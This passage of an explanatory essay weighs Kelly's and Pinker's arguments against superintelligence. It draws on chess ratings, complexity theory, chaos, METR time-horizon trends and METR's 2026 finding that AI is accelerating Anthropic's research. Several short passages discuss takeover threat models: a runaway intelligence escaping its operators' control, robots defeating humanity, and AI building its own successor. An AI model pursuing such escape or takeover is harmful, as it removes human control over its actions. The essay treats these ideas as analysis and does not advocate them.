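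A different objection is that people and language models aren't comparable in the way the commentary supposes. We got our idea of intelligence from people, and nobody fully understands how brains produce it, whereas engineers designed language models and know the procedure that trains them, which is mostly predicting text. On this view, judging both by their outputs wrongly treats them as similar things whose workings are equally unknown. People and models do differ, but knowing how a model was trained tells us surprisingly little about what it can do. Pinker knew the procedure as well as anyone outside the field, and he admitted in 2023 that he would never have guessed what it could produce.

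Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, criticizes the philosophy behind the commentary's claim, which he says derives from functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. If functionalism is true, a machine that consistently behaves intelligently is intelligent, but if it is false, a machine could behave that way without thinking. The models' scores can't be used to tell whether functionalism is true, because functionalists and their opponents expect the same scores.

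Chen and colleagues therefore use "intelligence" for a range of abilities that behaviour can show, while Salvaggio's objection applies only if the word also implies thought. Mollick avoids the problem by defining AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Like reading 4, his definition is about what a system can do. If Salvaggio is right, Fable 5.2 may do all of its work without thinking, but that would not change the number of acceptable projects, which was 99.

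## Evidence on the limits of intelligence

The 99 freelance projects show what one model could do in November 2026, but not how much better a machine could ever get, or how quickly. Kelly and Pinker made claims about both, and the evidence on them comes from game-playing programs, the mathematics of hard problems and the measured pace of progress.

### A finite limit can be a high one

Reading 6, that intelligence has no infinite scale, does not specify how high the limit is, and a limit can be too high to matter in practice. Speed is one of Kelly's own examples of a finite quantity. Its limit, the speed of light, is about 25 million times the roughly 12 metres per second that the fastest sprinters reach, so it makes no difference to any runner.

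Concerns about superintelligence assume only that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, not that it can grow forever. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, points out that neither I. J. Good nor Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term technological "singularity", claimed that intelligence could grow without limit. Vinge wrote of an intellectual runaway, and Gwern remarks that a runaway train escapes its operators' control without accelerating to the speed of light. Bostrom's definition requires only a large lead over people, which is also finite, and even Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence has an upper bound.

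A ceiling only slightly above us would be more reassuring, and a calculation by the technology writer Ramez Naam, quoted by Gwern, points that way. Naam assumed that the work of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, so a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work. He concluded that a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since the square root of 2 is 1.41, about 70% of 2. Gwern replies that the machine could do better just by copying itself.

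The calculation also starts from the wrong point. It assumes that a team with an intelligence of 1 can design a machine with an intelligence of 1, but in Naam's example the team has designed one with an intelligence of 2. On that basis, a designer with intelligence x produces a machine with intelligence 2√x. The successive machines have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and later ones approach 4 without reaching it. If the difficulty rises with the cube instead, the limit is 2.83. The units are arbitrary, and the calculation holds computing power fixed, which real developers don't. Still, steeply diminishing returns in this example lead to a ceiling well above the intelligence of the people who started the process.

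### Whether people are at the maximum

Kelly asked why humans couldn't already be at the maximum (reading 7). In chess, we aren't. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, probably the strongest chess program in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of about 94% per game. Its advantage grows over a series, and if no game ended in a draw, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Programs have also passed the best people at Go, and Gwern adds that by 2018 a human partner contributed nothing to a program's play in either game.

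These games show that people are not at the ceiling of every ability, but they can't show that we are below the ceiling of any other particular ability. In noughts and crosses, a careful adult already plays perfectly, so no superintelligence could do better. Chess and Go have exact rules, and a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Proving theorems and writing software are somewhat similar, because a computer can check the answer. Judging a stranger's honesty is not, and the ceiling there might be low because a face may not contain enough information.

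In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it hard to imagine that Isaac Newton was anywhere near the limits that physics sets on problem-solving. Evolution shaped Newton's brain under constraints unrelated to those limits, such as the width of the birth canal and the amount of food our ancestors could find. An engineer building a machine has neither constraint. This is a reason to expect room above human ability in more than chess, though it doesn't show how much anyone would gain by removing the constraints.

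Gains in intelligence might shrink as brains or machines get larger, and Gwern thinks they do in animals. A house mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but it is hard to argue that it is 284 times as clever. A cat has about 760 million and a human about 86 billion. Each extra neuron probably added less intelligence than the one before, yet humans still drove other species extinct and went to the moon. If the same holds for machines, diminishing returns would make machines smarter than us expensive to build, but would not make them harmless.

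### Limits that bind every mind

Some problems are hard for any mind. A salesman who has to tour ten cities and return to the first has 181,440 possible routes. With 20 cities he has about 60 million billion, and with 61 he has more routes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists know methods that avoid checking every route, but most believe that no method can find the exact best answer to every problem of this kind without the time growing impractically fast as the problems get larger. A version of this conjecture, called P ≠ NP, remains unproven. Raye argues in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that if it is true, it holds for every possible reasoner, since better shortcuts leave the problems in the same class of difficulty.

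Gwern accepts the mathematics but thinks it has little bearing on what AI can do. The conjecture concerns exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Programmers have solved the salesman's problem exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Even when difficulty grows at the same rate for two systems, the one with much more speed and computing power can handle much larger problems. Chess and Go are hard in this technical sense too, and programs far surpass people at both. Gwern also quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, as long as their rules of thumb were better than the ones we got from evolution.

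Every mind also depends on its data. To tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, an observer needs roughly 10,000 tosses, because in a shorter run chance alone often produces a gap of one percentage point. After only 100 tosses, greater intelligence would barely help. In this sense, Pinker is right that big data is still finite data. This limit matters most where observations are scarce, as with rare diseases or the causes of wars.

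Chaotic systems set a third limit. In weather forecasting, small errors in the starting measurements grow rapidly. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about 40. For many systems, the only way to learn a later state may be to simulate every step leading up to it. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, by iohanngrig, explains this idea, which comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram.

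The strongest objection to Gwern comes from lazygraduatestudent, an anonymous commenter who studies complexity theory. The commenter grants that constant factors and average cases matter, but thinks AI may never be able to predict chaotic systems really well, and adds that this doesn't make AI safe. An agent also doesn't always need a prediction. Gwern cites Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. For example, a town can build a dam to control floods that no one could forecast ten years ahead.

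Pinker's comparison with Laplace's demon draws on several of these limits. He is right that nobody will build such a demon, because no instrument could collect the data and no computer could do the calculations. But humans and chimpanzees both face all of these limits, and humans are far more capable. To rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, the limits would have to cap intelligence at about the human level, and Pinker gives no reason to think they do.

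Gwern illustrates the point with a parable in which a worm with 302 neurons argues that a creature with a thousand would gain almost nothing, because mazes get exponentially harder as they grow. The parable isn't evidence, but it shows a flaw in the argument from hard problems, since the same reasoning would have ruled out human intelligence.

### Whether progress is exponential

In 2017 Kelly saw "zero evidence" that AI was doubling in power at regular intervals by any measure. The best-known evidence against him now comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR gives models software tasks, records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks, and uses each model's successes and failures to fit a curve of its chance of success against that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. *Why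 it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results.

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From the first row to the last, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. METR first estimated a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a later update, gives a figure of about 3.5 months for recent models, or a tenfold increase each year. By this measure, AI has improved exponentially, which Kelly said no measure showed.

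The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. David Rein of METR wrote that he and his colleagues "really mean it" when they call the measurement extremely noisy. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

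Measuring at 50% success also makes the models look more capable than a stricter threshold would. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unlike real work. A computer can score every task, no task involves working with anyone else, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. METR acknowledges these differences from real work.

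Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took people about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times too long. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. A large gap remains, and at OpenAI the actual task length grew more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

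The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost linearly, by Epoch's estimate about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. The index's linear rise and the horizon's exponential growth would then reflect the same progress, so the linear rise would not be evidence for Kelly.

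The table shows four hypothetical models, each ten points above the last. The middle columns use Epoch's formula and its figures for ARC-AGI, one of the benchmarks in the index. The last column uses the rule of thumb. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Capability index | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Odds of success | Length of task, relative to the first model |
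|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 4% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 140 | 25% | 0.33 | 4 |
| 150 | 72% | 2.6 | 16 |
| 160 | 95% | 20 | 64 |

The index rises steadily. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens out as it approaches 100%. The odds grow nearly eightfold at each step and the task length fourfold. An optimist, a pessimist and a person who sees nothing unusual could each choose a column that supports their view. Marcus made a similar choice in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, when METR's chart alarmed many people, by pointing out that Claude Mythos Preview was not far off the existing trend on Epoch's index.

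Kelly's first claim therefore weakens his fourth. If intelligence has no single scale, it has no natural unit, and nobody can say whether AI "doubles in power" without first choosing something to count. His statement about "zero evidence" depends on that choice as much as Kurzweil's forecast does. Kurzweil's picture of levels added at a steady pace is a fair description of the capability index so far, but the same progress looks explosive when measured in hours of work.

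Some facts are the same in every column. The model at 160 ranks above the model at 150 whichever scale we use, and the date a model first wins an olympiad medal doesn't depend on the unit. These facts show that the models improved a great deal in a few years, but we can't use them to decide whether to call the improvement exponential.

### Thinking without experiments

Reading 8, that thinking alone cannot solve problems that need experiments, should matter least in mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many included Lean proofs, which a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and outsiders had verified little of the collection. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. A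 machine can now produce mathematics faster than people can read it, so the delay has moved from finding proofs to checking them and deciding which ones matter.

Biology is closer to what Kelly had in mind. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A Copenhagen group then told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, the announcement followed years of laboratory work that thinking could not have replaced. Claude may still have contributed by connecting existing results, which is scientific work, but the case can't show that a model discovers new biology by thought alone.

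Kelly's claim is strongest when applied to the speed of thought. Suppose a laboratory spends one month thinking up each candidate drug and eleven months testing it, tests one candidate at a time, and succeeds with the tenth. The project takes ten years. If a machine made the thinking instantaneous, it would still take more than nine. But if the machine chose candidates so well that the second one worked, the project would take two years, even though each test still took eleven months. Kelly partly allows for this when he says that simulations help researchers pick the most promising paths.

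Pinker adds that a real system must learn "one domain at a time". A person has to learn that way, but a company can run many copies of a program at once, as Gwern points out, while training a human Go champion takes more than 15 years. A thousand copies can't make a cell divide faster, but with enough equipment they could run a thousand experiments side by side. Reading 8 is true, and it sets a minimum time for each experiment, but it doesn't determine how many experiments a project needs or how many can run at once.

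Aaronson imagines a mammoth making a similar argument, that the new hairless apes are clever but it is bigger and stronger, and thought alone doesn't make spears. The mammoth would have been right in the short term. Aaronson estimates that humans took between 10,000 and a million years to become a catastrophe for other large animals. Computers work faster than Stone Age toolmakers, but a machine would still need someone or something to make its spears or microchips.

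### AI that speeds up AI research

Kelly applied reading 8 to intelligence itself. He saw no evidence that thinking about intelligence could, on its own, create more of it, and said inventing new minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. People who expect runaway improvement think AI can do most of that work too. Until recently there was hardly any evidence either way.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November after an 11-week investigation inside the company, concludes that AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so the company made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.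 The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's very uncertain estimate of AI's share as about 80%.

METR's figure is higher than what Anthropic had claimed because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times in September and 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

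There are several reasons to treat the 1.9 figure with caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real gains. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Finally, the figure compares points per year on one index, so it depends on the choice of scale as much as any other rate.

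Readers also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, and he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. METR had access that no outsider normally gets and took no payment, so its judgement deserves some weight, but readers have to take it on trust.

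An earlier test by METR, which outsiders can inspect, found much smaller gains. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and in two years they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast version. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain. People spent most of their time on ideas that failed, much as Kelly's remark about trial and error would suggest. The models inside Anthropic are newer and work alongside its staff, so both results can be right.

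Experiments also limit how much faster research can go. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a sense of how much by modeling progress as the combined effect of more training compute and better methods. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Suppose compute and methods each contribute one unit of progress per year. Doubling progress to four units without faster growth in compute would require three units from methods, so they would have to improve three times as fast. If methods already supplied two thirds of progress, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast.

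Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so with a fixed amount of compute the pace rises only with the square root of the labour. Tripling the pace therefore takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that they worked about 12 times as fast with its best internal model. METR regards those polls as very weak evidence, but Cotra is struck by how close the figure is to her estimate.

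If her model is roughly right, Kelly was right that intelligence needs more than thought to improve itself, but he underestimated how much extra thinking would still speed up progress. Under her model, nine times as much thinking triples the pace of progress in methods and doubles the pace overall. That is a large effect, and it could grow as AI models improve.

How long this growth can continue is much less clear. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and says it isn't confident. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the consensus even among people who worry most about AI is that extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a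 few months.

By December 2026, nobody had reported an AI that improves itself without people. Anthropic's researchers told METR that their work advances mainly with AI's help, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that he also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, and that nobody outside the company could verify the old or the new date.
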